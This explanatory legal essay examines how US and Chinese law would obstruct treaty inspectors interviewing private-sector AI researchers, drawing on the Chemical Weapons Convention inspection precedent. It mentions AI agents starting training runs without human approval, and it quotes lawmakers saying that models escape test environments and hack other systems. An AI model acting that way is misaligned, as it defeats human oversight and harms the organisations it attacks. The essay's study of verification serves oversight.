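# Domestic legal obstacles to treaty interviews of private-sector AI researchers

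## What a treaty interview would involve and which laws it meets

In a treaty interview, inspectors working under an international agreement question a person to check whether a state is complying with the agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already talk to scientists and employees as well as visiting power plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a comparable agency for AI, treats this combination as the gold standard in arms control.

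Several authors want something similar for a treaty that would limit AI research. Most of the people inspectors would question work for private companies, which creates obstacles under national law. The US Constitution restricts when officials may enter a company's premises and when they may force a person to talk. Other laws, in both the United States and China, punish people for telling foreigners certain things, even if they are willing to talk. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States spent 1992 to 1998 reconciling with its Constitution.

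### Why question researchers at all

Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips, which are expensive, specialised and countable. Research is harder to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far smarter than humans. It restricts research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". A satellite or a power meter is unlikely to detect such an effort, but the people who did the work know about it.

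Interviews also cover more kinds of commitment than technical checks do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that technical checks usually test narrow claims about a model, while an interviewer can ask whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment. They estimate that states could have interviews running in under a year, whereas many of the technical methods they survey need several years of development first.

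It is unclear how well interviews would work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list them as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside chip features, monitoring devices, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Interviews could help because a large group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent, so an employee may accidentally reveal a violation. The groups are large, with the developers' own papers listing 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 to Meta's Llama 3 and 712 to Google's Gemini. But a violator could confine the work to a few vetted and closely watched people, who might lie well. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people who know anything. For example, an honest engineer may be unable to report a training run that an AI agent started by itself at night.

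### What the proposals would have inspectors do

The main proposals differ on who would conduct the interviews. Scher and Thiergart envisage international inspectors meeting AI personnel in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Article IX of the MIRI draft assigns the interviews to the United States and China, with a division of the treaty's technical body coordinating. The interviewees would be people who once worked on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring areas, and their home state may oversee the conversation "to ensure no misconduct". The draft lists interviews among the methods that the treaty body "could" adopt, so it does not guarantee that any will take place. Scher and colleagues think the numbers are manageable because the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps some hundreds are critical to frontier work.

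*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) goes further by proposing a "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs. They would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could question employees about their work. An inspector who has already read the logs can ask much more specific questions than one who meets an engineer in a hotel without having seen them.

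Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope that the parties agree on beforehand, because an open conversation could reveal sensitive information. Choussat and Khoja mostly accept that risk, arguing that AI companies already lose secrets through staff turnover, office chat and espionage, so inspection would change little. Their prediction may be right, but it would not help an engineer whose employer sues, because information can still be a secret in law even if a spy could have stolen it.

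The proposals barely cover national law. Scher and Thiergart's entry on interviews assumes that countries have already agreed to allow them, and their report assumes that major future AI projects will involve the state. A government that runs a lab can instruct its staff to cooperate, which removes much of the legal problem, but the problem remains when the lab is a private company. Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality as a problem to solve through the choice of questions, and they leave the design of institutions outside their focus.

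The MIRI draft does the most to address domestic law. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency, penalise banned research, and enact or amend statutes "as necessary" for those penalties. The duty to legislate does not extend to interviews, for which there is only a general duty to assist, so a state could apparently leave every interview optional and still comply. Article X voids nondisclosure agreements for whistleblowers and gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site. The commentary lists US export rules among the existing tools for containing dangerous research, but those rules could also stop an American engineer from answering a Chinese interviewer.

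Choussat and Khoja do not discuss national law, and they present a joint slowdown as a question of political will. They compare treaty inspectors to those who question staff at nuclear plants and banks, but those inspectors work for domestic regulators, under statutes written for those industries. They also cite the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads. Those warheads were on military bases, and a government needs no warrant to let inspectors onto its own base.

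### Voluntary and compelled interviews

Refusing to answer brings a legal penalty in a compelled interview but not in a voluntary one. Some researchers would probably volunteer. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. But signing a statement is very different from describing one's own project to a foreign official, and the people inspectors most need to hear from are the most likely to decline.

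A treaty that relied on volunteers would avoid most of the constitutional questions, but not the laws and contracts that restrict disclosure. The rules on subpoenas (official orders to testify or hand over documents) and the right against self-incrimination protect people who do not want to speak, so they matter when the state compels an interview. Nondisclosure agreements, trade secret law, export controls and Chinese secrecy law restrict even people who want to speak. The engineer's consent cannot waive these restrictions, because they protect the employer or the state.

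### Who asks the questions

Companies would probably accept questions from an international body more readily than from any other questioner. The IAEA's standard safeguards terms require it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and Scher and colleagues note that staff who leak face criminal penalties. But international inspectors cannot summon anyone in California on their own authority. A US agency or court would have to issue the order under implementing legislation, the national statute that gives a treaty effect inside a country. When an engineer explains controlled technology to an inspector, how US export rules apply depends on the inspector's nationality, even if the inspector works for an international body.

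If the questioner is a rival state, the prohibitions on speaking apply fully, because the engineer is talking directly to officials of the government that the export controls or secrecy laws are meant to keep from getting the information. Both the MIRI draft and whole-lab inspection use this arrangement because neither the United States nor China is likely to rely on someone else's interview notes for its security.

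The third possibility is that the researcher's own government conducts the interview on the treaty's behalf and passes on the results. This fits most easily into existing law. American agencies routinely question American companies, and an engineer who explains a training method to a US official has not exported anything. The government becomes responsible for the export question, since it decides what to send abroad. Self-incrimination becomes a more pressing concern, because the government asking the questions can also prosecute. The arrangement also depends on the other side believing that the transcript is accurate.

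So the interviewers who raise the fewest domestic legal problems are those the other state has least reason to trust. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. That might ease fears about the interviewers' motives, but it would not remove the export problem, since they would still be foreigners.

### How a treaty ranks against national law

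In the United States, a ratified treaty can remove some of these obstacles. A treaty that takes effect directly in domestic law ranks equally with federal statutes, below the Constitution and above state law, so it would override conflicting California contract law.

The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith had killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Agreements with both countries let US military courts try such cases, and courts-martial convicted both women without juries. The government argued that the statute authorizing the trials was a proper way to carry out those agreements. Justice Black answered that no agreement with a foreign nation can give Congress or any other branch a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

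Black wrote for only four justices. Two more, Frankfurter and Harlan, agreed with the result on the narrower ground that these were capital cases. But Black could cite older decisions for the same rule, and the Court has not retreated from it since. The best counterexample was *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which a treaty had allowed Congress to legislate on a subject that might otherwise have belonged to the states. Black noted that this treaty did not conflict with the Constitution. A treaty may therefore widen the range of subjects on which Congress can act, but it cannot lift the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches or the Fifth Amendment's rule against forced self-incrimination. Black also noted that a later statute prevails over a conflicting treaty in American courts, so Congress could grant inspectors an interview right and later cancel it.

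Many treaties do not directly become domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ruling by the International Court of Justice did not bind the Texas courts. The international court had found that the United States violated the right of prisoners like José Medellín, a Mexican national on death row in Texas, to contact their consulate. Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide* quotes the central passage, under which a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty's own text shows that it is meant to be "self-executing" and the United States ratifies it on that basis. President George W. Bush had also issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but that was not enough either, as Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* explains. A president who ratified an AI treaty therefore could not use the treaty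 and a memorandum alone to make a private engineer answer an inspector. The usual view is that only Congress can make refusal a crime, by passing a statute, whatever the treaty says.

China also puts its constitution first, at least on paper. Its Foreign Relations Law of 2023 provides that treaties must not contravene the constitution.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about its power to make treaties. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. An American court could therefore be right to block an interview under domestic law and still put the United States in breach of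 the treaty. Baker and colleagues write that verifiers could presume a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the treaty could define the refusal itself as a breach. China might then treat an American engineer's proper use of a constitutional right as evidence of cheating. The treaty text has to address this possibility in advance.

### What exists in December 2026

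No binding treaty provides for interviews of AI researchers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is also voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

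The United States and China agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts their next meeting in mid-December. Neither side offered in these announcements to let inspectors enter a lab or question its staff.

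### The example interview

Suppose the United States and China have ratified a treaty that forbids AI systems from starting large training runs without human approval. Inspectors ask to interview two engineers. Engineer A is a Chinese national who works at a private lab in California. Engineer B works at a company lab in Beijing. The inspectors ask both the same four questions.

| Question | Engineer A, California | Engineer B, Beijing |
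|---|---|---|
| Q1. What have you worked on since January? | Nondisclosure agreements | Employer confidentiality; secrecy law if the state is a client |
| Q2. Did an AI agent start a training run without human approval? | Self-incrimination | Secrecy law |
| Q3. How does the training method work? | Trade secrets; export controls | Trade secrets; export, data and secrecy law |
| Q4. Who ordered it? | Self-incrimination; nondisclosure agreements | Secrecy and intelligence law, above all if an official gave the order |

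Inspectors would probably open with Q1 because they can check the answer against colleagues' answers and company records. But A has very likely signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing specified information, and it may cover the name of an unreleased project.

Q2 is about the violation itself. A truthful "yes" could become evidence against A if Congress has made such runs a crime and A was involved in this one, but a truthful "no" creates no risk of prosecution. Q4 carries the same risk as a "yes" to Q2, since the answer may be "I did".

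Companies would fight Q3 hardest. The method may be a trade secret, which is valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It may also be controlled technology. US law treats releasing such technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Because of A's nationality, the lab may therefore have needed a licence just to let A work on the method. If the inspectors are Chinese officials, A would also be describing an American employer's secrets to A's own government.

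For B, the danger of answering depends largely on how Chinese authorities label the information. A state secret is information they have formally classified for national security. A work secret is unclassified official information whose leak would do harm. B may not know which label applies, if either does, so even answering Q1 could be dangerous.

Where the interview takes place also matters. If it is held at a neutral location, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, the inspectors don't have to enter the lab. If they want to question A at a desk with the run logs open on the screen, they need a lawful way to enter private property. The United States had to find one for chemical weapons inspectors in the 1990s.

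## How the United States admitted chemical weapons inspectors to private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have ordinary uses. Makers of felt-tip pens, for example, use thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. To check compliance, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that administers the treaty, therefore have to enter private factories.

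A routine inspection is a scheduled check of a site that a state has declared under the treaty. A challenge inspection can take place at any site, declared or not, when another state suspects a violation and requests an inspection. In the United States, both had to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and usually requires officials to get a judge's warrant before searching private property.

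### The problem in 1992

American officials began working on how to admit inspectors to private plants before negotiators had finished the treaty. Stockton (1992) wrote *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. It examined a 1991 draft of the treaty that would have let inspectors enter without warrants.

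The Fourth Amendment restrains the US government, and OPCW inspectors do not work for that government, so it was not obvious that the amendment applied to them. Burrus Carnahan, a lawyer who wrote about the treaty in 1991, thought that it limited them no more than it limits private individuals. Stockton disagreed, arguing that Congress would have to pass a statute authorising the inspections and cannot give foreign officials a power that its own officials lack. American officials would also take part throughout, from issuing the inspectors' visas to reviewing their final report, and would have to use compulsion if an owner refused entry. The Justice Department and the treaty's critics later also assumed that the amendment applied. By Stockton's reasoning, it would also apply to a Chinese inspector who entered a California lab under an American statute.

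Stockton wanted routine inspections to proceed without warrants, because a judge who refused one could put the United States in breach of the treaty. US courts allow some warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries, so Stockton proposed a federal scheme to bring chemical plants under that exception.

Challenge inspections were "the most difficult constitutional problem" in the study. They start from suspicion, which is when the Fourth Amendment protects people most strongly. Owners cannot predict them, and the draft treaty set few limits on where inspectors could look. Stockton found declared sites harder than undeclared ones because, under the American negotiating position of 1991, the United States could refuse a challenge inspection that would violate American law only if the site was undeclared. A judge could therefore block an inspection of an undeclared site without putting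 the country in breach of the treaty. For these sites Stockton recommended administrative warrants, which courts grant for regulatory inspections under neutral selection standards, without requiring suspicion of a crime. For declared sites the choice was to apply the exception for closely regulated industries as broadly as possible, or to renegotiate the text so that the United States could refuse.

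### The Justice Department's argument

By September 1996 the Clinton administration had given up on inspecting without warrants, except in emergencies. Richard Shiffrin, a government lawyer, explained its position to a Senate subcommittee in the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996).

Officials would first ask the plant's owner for consent, since a search the owner agrees to needs no warrant. Shiffrin expected most owners to agree because the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty. The government would also negotiate "facility agreements" with the OPCW, setting out detailed procedures for particular plants, so that companies would know what they were agreeing to.

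If the owner of a declared site refused an inspection, the government would apply for an administrative warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an agency can get such a warrant without evidence of a violation if it meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards for inspecting that business. Shiffrin argued that treaty inspections would meet this test because the OPCW would choose plants by neutral criteria, owners who had declared their plants would know to expect visits, and environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act already regulated the industry heavily.

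Shiffrin would have used the same kind of warrant for a challenge inspection of a declared site. This looks like the weakest step in the argument, because a state that asks for a challenge inspection has accused the plant of something, so the site is no longer chosen by neutral criteria.

Shiffrin conceded that an administrative warrant might be unavailable for an undeclared site with no link to the chemical industry, such as a warehouse. The government might then need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. Sometimes the evidence would fall short and the inspection could not go ahead. The Justice Department maintained that the United States would still comply with the treaty, because a constitutional savings clause lets a country limit an inspection where its constitution requires it.

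This last situation matters a great deal for AI because a small team doing banned research on ordinary hardware is unlikely to work at a declared site.

### The critics

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that heavy regulation should not reduce a company's privacy. In Senate testimony he called the closely regulated exception "pernicious to the core" because it lets agencies use regulation to avoid the Fourth Amendment. He believed that a disinterested judge must find particular facts that justify each search, and that a neutral selection procedure is not enough. His argument challenged the Supreme Court's case law as much as the treaty. The Court had accepted administrative warrants since 1967, so it was unlikely to stop routine inspections on this ground.

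Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, made a narrower and stronger case about an implementing bill that reached the Senate on 17 April 1997. The bill directed judges to issue a warrant promptly for any inspection, including a challenge inspection, once the government had sworn that the treaty was in force, the site was subject to the type of inspection requested, officials had followed the procedures, and the inspection would be reasonable in manner and scope. None of these statements is evidence of wrongdoing at the site. Yet a challenge inspection begins with an accusation and can reach any building in the country, even a home, so Hersey and Ventura argued that it needed real probable cause. They doubted that the government could often show it, since the accusing state would probably pass on allegations without specific evidence.

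The bill also barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop an inspection. Stockton had recommended such a ban, with damages for anyone the inspectors harmed. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, answered that money cannot remedy an unlawful search any more than it can remedy censorship, and Pilon made a similar comparison.

Pilon also objected to the use of foreign inspectors. Drawing on an analysis by the law professor John Yoo, he argued that only officials answerable to the American people may exercise federal power, which would bar foreigners from conducting searches under a federal statute. To address this, Yoo proposed that a federal judicial officer issue a warrant before the search.

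Rotunda also argued that courts are more likely to find a search scheme unreasonable if it is easy to evade. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for state office to pass a drug test. One reason was that candidates chose the test date, so most drug users could simply abstain beforehand. Rotunda thought the chemical inspections had a similar weakness, because inspectors could check trucks leaving a site but not private cars, and a car boot can hold enough of some chemicals to kill many people. His argument could also apply to treaty interviews if a violator could keep the few people who knew about a banned project off the interview list. But *Chandler* is less of a threat to a scheme that uses warrants, because the Georgia tests involved neither a warrant nor suspicion.

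### Condition 28 and the 1998 Act

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. It attached 28 conditions, all binding on the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). On warrants, it largely sided with the critics. Condition 28 required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that if an owner refused consent, the government would get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. This went further than the Justice Department had proposed, because it made no exception for challenge inspections of declared sites.

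President Clinton signed the certification the next day. Its text, in the White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997), repeats the condition almost word for word. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, but the implementing legislation, which the United States needed to carry out inspections of private plants, became law only on 21 October 1998, almost eighteen months later.

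The table shows what the government would have needed at each stage if an owner refused consent.

| Type of inspection | Stockton, 1992 | Justice Department, 1996 | Condition 28 and the 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Preferably no warrant | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Challenge, declared site | No warrant, or a right for the United States to refuse | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
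| Challenge, undeclared site | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant, if an administrative one is unobtainable | Criminal warrant |

The requirements for challenge inspections became stricter at every stage. Drafters of an AI treaty should probably expect the Senate to tighten the requirements in whatever the executive branch first proposes.

The 1998 Act, now the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter, makes the State Department the "National Authority", which must authorise every inspection and send the owner written notice. For a routine inspection, the notice must go out within six hours of the OPCW's notification, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains how the OPCW chose the site. For a challenge inspection, the National Authority chooses when to give notice, and the notice must include the accusing state's evidence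 or reasons.

The government must then ask for consent. The warrant rules, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, let the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason". If that happens before a routine inspection, the government submits a sworn statement to a federal judge, normally without the owner present. It must show that:

- the treaty is in force, and the site has to report data under the Act and is open to routine inspection;
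- the inspection has a permitted purpose, set dates and a list of the items, documents and areas that inspectors will search;
- the OPCW chose the site by the treaty's procedures, which for some chemicals means a weighted random draw;
- the inspection stays within the Act's caps. Most types of site can have no more than two routine inspections a year, and for some types there is a national limit of 20.

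A judge who receives a complete statement "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

For a challenge inspection, the government needs probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the Act. An AI statute with the same rule would have to make the banned research a domestic crime, because a breach of the treaty alone would not support a criminal warrant. The accusing state would also have to supply much of the evidence. If China learned of a secret training run from a source inside a California lab, it might be unable to persuade an American judge without exposing the source. Stockton foresaw this problem and gave it as one reason for avoiding warrants.

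The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry or to disrupt, delay or otherwise impede an authorised inspection. The civil penalty is up to $25,000, down from $50,000 in the 1997 bill, and each further day counts as a separate violation. A person who knowingly breaks the rule can also go to prison for up to a year. Since the Act lets owners withhold consent freely, an owner presumably risks these penalties only by obstructing an inspection that already has consent or a warrant.

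Congress therefore met most of the critics' procedural demands. Every inspection now requires consent or a warrant, and a challenge inspection without consent requires probable cause. Congress also removed the ban on injunctions, and anyone subject to a search can challenge the Act's constitutionality in federal court. Foreigners still carry out the inspections, but an FBI agent accompanies them on nearly every visit, and the president can object to individual inspectors without court review.

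Congress did much less about the complaint that inspections would miss violations. Private cars leaving a plant stayed exempt from inspection. The president can also deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". In an AI statute, a similar clause could keep inspectors out of every leading lab, since a president could plausibly call any of them important to national security. China would presumably want the same right. Pilon had warned that the more Congress did to make the treaty constitutional, the less the treaty would serve its purpose. His warning seems too strong for routine inspections, where a judge has little room to refuse a warrant, but it has some merit for challenge inspections.

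Congress also rejected one of Stockton's main recommendations. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court had held that a contractor who agreed to let the government inspect his accounts gave up his claim to privacy in them. Stockton proposed extending this principle by adding a clause to the federal purchasing rules under which contractors would consent to treaty inspections in advance. The clause would have covered contractors that held listed chemicals and all those whose work involved national security. The U.S. Code instead forbids the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, as a condition of a federal contract or any other federal benefit.

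The ban applies only to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Congress could allow agencies to require waivers under an AI treaty. Labs that sell models to the government might accept a waiver as a condition of the contract. But the requirement would not cover a lab with no federal business, and a company's waiver would not bind the people who work there.

### What an owner's consent covers

The Act lets inspectors examine "all things within the premises" that bear on compliance, such as records, processes and vehicles, but its list does not include conversations with staff. A Commerce Department regulation, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, allows inspectors on a routine visit to hold formal interviews with staff. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the regulation and leads the host team, the American officials who escort inspectors around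 private plants. The company has four hours after receiving notice to consent, and if it does not, BIS will seek an administrative warrant. An owner who consents agrees to give access to the site, to the records inspectors need, and to "interviews with facility personnel".

The BIS consent rule may be the closest thing in American law to a rule for treaty interviews, but it would not guarantee answers. Whoever consents does so on behalf of the facility. An owner can open the building, hand over company records and make employees available, but cannot waive the employees' own constitutional rights, such as an engineer's right against self-incrimination. The rule also sets no penalty for an employee who stays silent. A prosecutor might argue that a silent employee was impeding the inspection, but the Act's ban on impeding does not mention questions or answers, and punishing someone for withholding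 an incriminating answer would conflict with the Fifth Amendment. The interview is probably best seen as voluntary for the employee, even if the employer has agreed to it. An employer might still fire someone who refused, which is strong pressure but not a legal penalty.

Employees' belongings raise a similar problem. Stockton cited *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), in which the Supreme Court said that employees who bring a closed bag or briefcase to work still have an expectation of privacy in its contents. By analogy, a lab's consent would cover the run logs on its own computers but probably not Engineer A's personal phone, even if A had used it to discuss the training run.

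The rule has other gaps. Consent does not cover information controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology, and inspectors may receive such technology only with government authorisation. The head of the host team decides whether a request to see an area, building, item or record is reasonable, but the rule assigns no one to decide whether an interview question is. If the owner refuses consent, the administrative warrant lists items, documents and areas but not people to question, so it could give inspectors access to Engineer A's desk without entitling them to answers from the engineer.

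BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives even less guidance on interviews during challenge inspections, because it has no express provision for them. The inspection follows the treaty's procedures if the owner consents and the terms of the criminal warrant if not.

If the AI treaty in the example used the chemical rules and the lab consented to a routine inspection, inspectors could ask Engineer A all four questions in person. A could still decline to say whether an AI agent started a training run without approval (Q2) or who ordered it (Q4), and would have good reason to decline because an FBI agent would accompany the inspectors.

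### Research and personnel data

In 1996 Shiffrin told senators that, under a draft bill, inspections would not extend to research or personnel data "to the extent possible" consistent with the treaty. The final version, in the U.S. Code, says that inspections may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, among other categories, unless "required by the Convention". This is firmer than Shiffrin's phrase because inspectors can get the data only if the treaty requires it, but both versions allow access when it does.

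Chemical inspectors can usually do their work without seeing a company's research. They mainly need to know which chemicals a plant made, how much it made, and where it sent them, and they can learn this from equipment, samples, and production and shipping records. The exclusion for sales data does not cover shipments.

An AI treaty that limits research could not use the same exclusion, because its inspectors would need to examine research. The answers to Q1, about Engineer A's work since January, and Q3, about how the training method works, are research data. A company might call the answer to Q4 personnel data, since it identifies who gave an order. If Congress copied the 1998 wording, a treaty that expressly required inspectors to examine research would override the exclusion, which would then give companies almost no protection. If the treaty were instead vague about what inspectors could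 see, a lab could cite the exclusion against nearly every useful question.

Congress could keep a shorter list of off-limits subjects. A statute could exclude salaries, prices and marketing plans with little loss of evidence, because they would rarely show whether an AI agent started a training run. Research would need another kind of protection, such as the narrow, agreed scope for questions that Baker and colleagues recommend.

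## Whether AI companies could be inspected on the same terms

Under the 1998 Act, every chemical inspection needs either consent or a warrant. An AI statute could let inspectors make routine visits without a warrant, as Stockton had wanted for chemical plants. That would be constitutional only if courts extended the exception for closely regulated industries to frontier AI, and as of December 2026 they probably would not. Treaty inspectors could still inspect AI companies without that exception, because administrative warrants are also available for ordinary businesses.

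### The test for inspecting without a warrant

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his list of vehicles. He had neither, so they searched the yard under a state statute, without a warrant, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because an owner in a closely regulated trade can expect less privacy. Even in such a trade, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions:

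1. The regulation serves a substantial government interest.
2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to stand in for a warrant, so that owners know to expect visits and officials cannot choose targets at will.

Prosecutors could use what the police found, even though the inspection was regulatory. Logs that treaty inspectors found at Engineer A's lab could likewise become evidence against A.

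The Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the rule down 5–4 because owners could not get a neutral official to review the demand before they faced a penalty.

The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not pose a comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". They needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but so many businesses face similar rules that treating these as close regulation would leave little of the warrant requirement. SCOTUSblog read the decision as confining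 the exception to "intrinsically dangerous" industries. But lower courts have not treated the list as closed. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the federal appeals court covering California added the state's massage businesses.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) gives two rationales for the exception: some trades are especially dangerous to the public, and a heavily regulated business has little privacy left to protect. It suggests readers may find the second rationale circular. Frontier AI fits the first much better than the second.

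Evidence of danger is easy to find. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, has said that companies' models break out of test environments and hack other firms' systems. Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes developers losing control of AI agents. A lab could answer that its offices are full of people writing software. It could also argue, as Sotomayor did about hotels, that almost any business can be misused. But the danger from a lab comes from its main product rather than from what some customers do on the premises, as at a hotel.

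Regulation of AI companies is thin. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The state is still deciding how to implement it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three state frameworks that require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and that cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million.

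None of those duties involves an official entering a lab. In *Patel*, the Court looked for a scheme comprehensive enough that owners would know to expect "periodic inspections undertaken for specific purposes". A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't give a company that notice. New York's highest court also rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so state officials enforcing the RAISE Act would presumably need warrants even if the federal exception applied.

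A lab's lawyers could quote the supporters of new legislation. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that "the companies write their own rules". That is a good argument for passing her bill, but it undercuts any claim that the industry is closely regulated today.

Congress could change this fairly quickly. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court said that a new industry such as nuclear power could qualify without a long history of regulation. According to the Court's official summary of *Burger*, junkyards were likewise closely regulated because of the nature of the statute governing them. Still, a bare power to search would probably not be enough, and the AI statute would also need substantial rules for inspectors to check. In *Patel*, Sotomayor wrote that the city "wisely"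 did not argue that the inspection rule itself made hotels closely regulated.

Three federal bills would supply such rules to different degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden the state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

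| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds to the case for "closely regulated" |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no inspections |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Little, since it sets no binding federal safety standards |
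| MONITOR Act | Pending in Congress | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Binding standards, with government evaluators inside companies |

The MONITOR Act would make AI look more like liquor or firearms, which require a licence to sell. A licence requirement alone is weak evidence that an industry is closely regulated, since every business in Los Angeles needs a licence, but a requirement specific to one dangerous product is stronger evidence. However, the bill relies on independent organisations to test models, so labs would have less reason to expect government inspectors.

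The SAFE AI Act would help most. Its sponsors published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they were deployed, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. The oversight requirement is close to the rule behind Q2, the question of whether an AI agent started a training run without human approval.

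But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so no company would be operating under them before mid-2028, even if Congress passed the bill at once. The bill would also give labs notice only that American officials will test their models, not that Chinese inspectors may question their engineers, so the treaty's implementing legislation would have to add that purpose expressly. If both states agreed that each government would question its own researchers and pass on the results, the evaluators might be more useful as interviewers, since they would already be on site.

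### How a treaty inspection would fare under the three conditions

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and courts accepted that frontier AI is closely regulated, the government would easily show a substantial interest in preventing the harms the treaty addresses.

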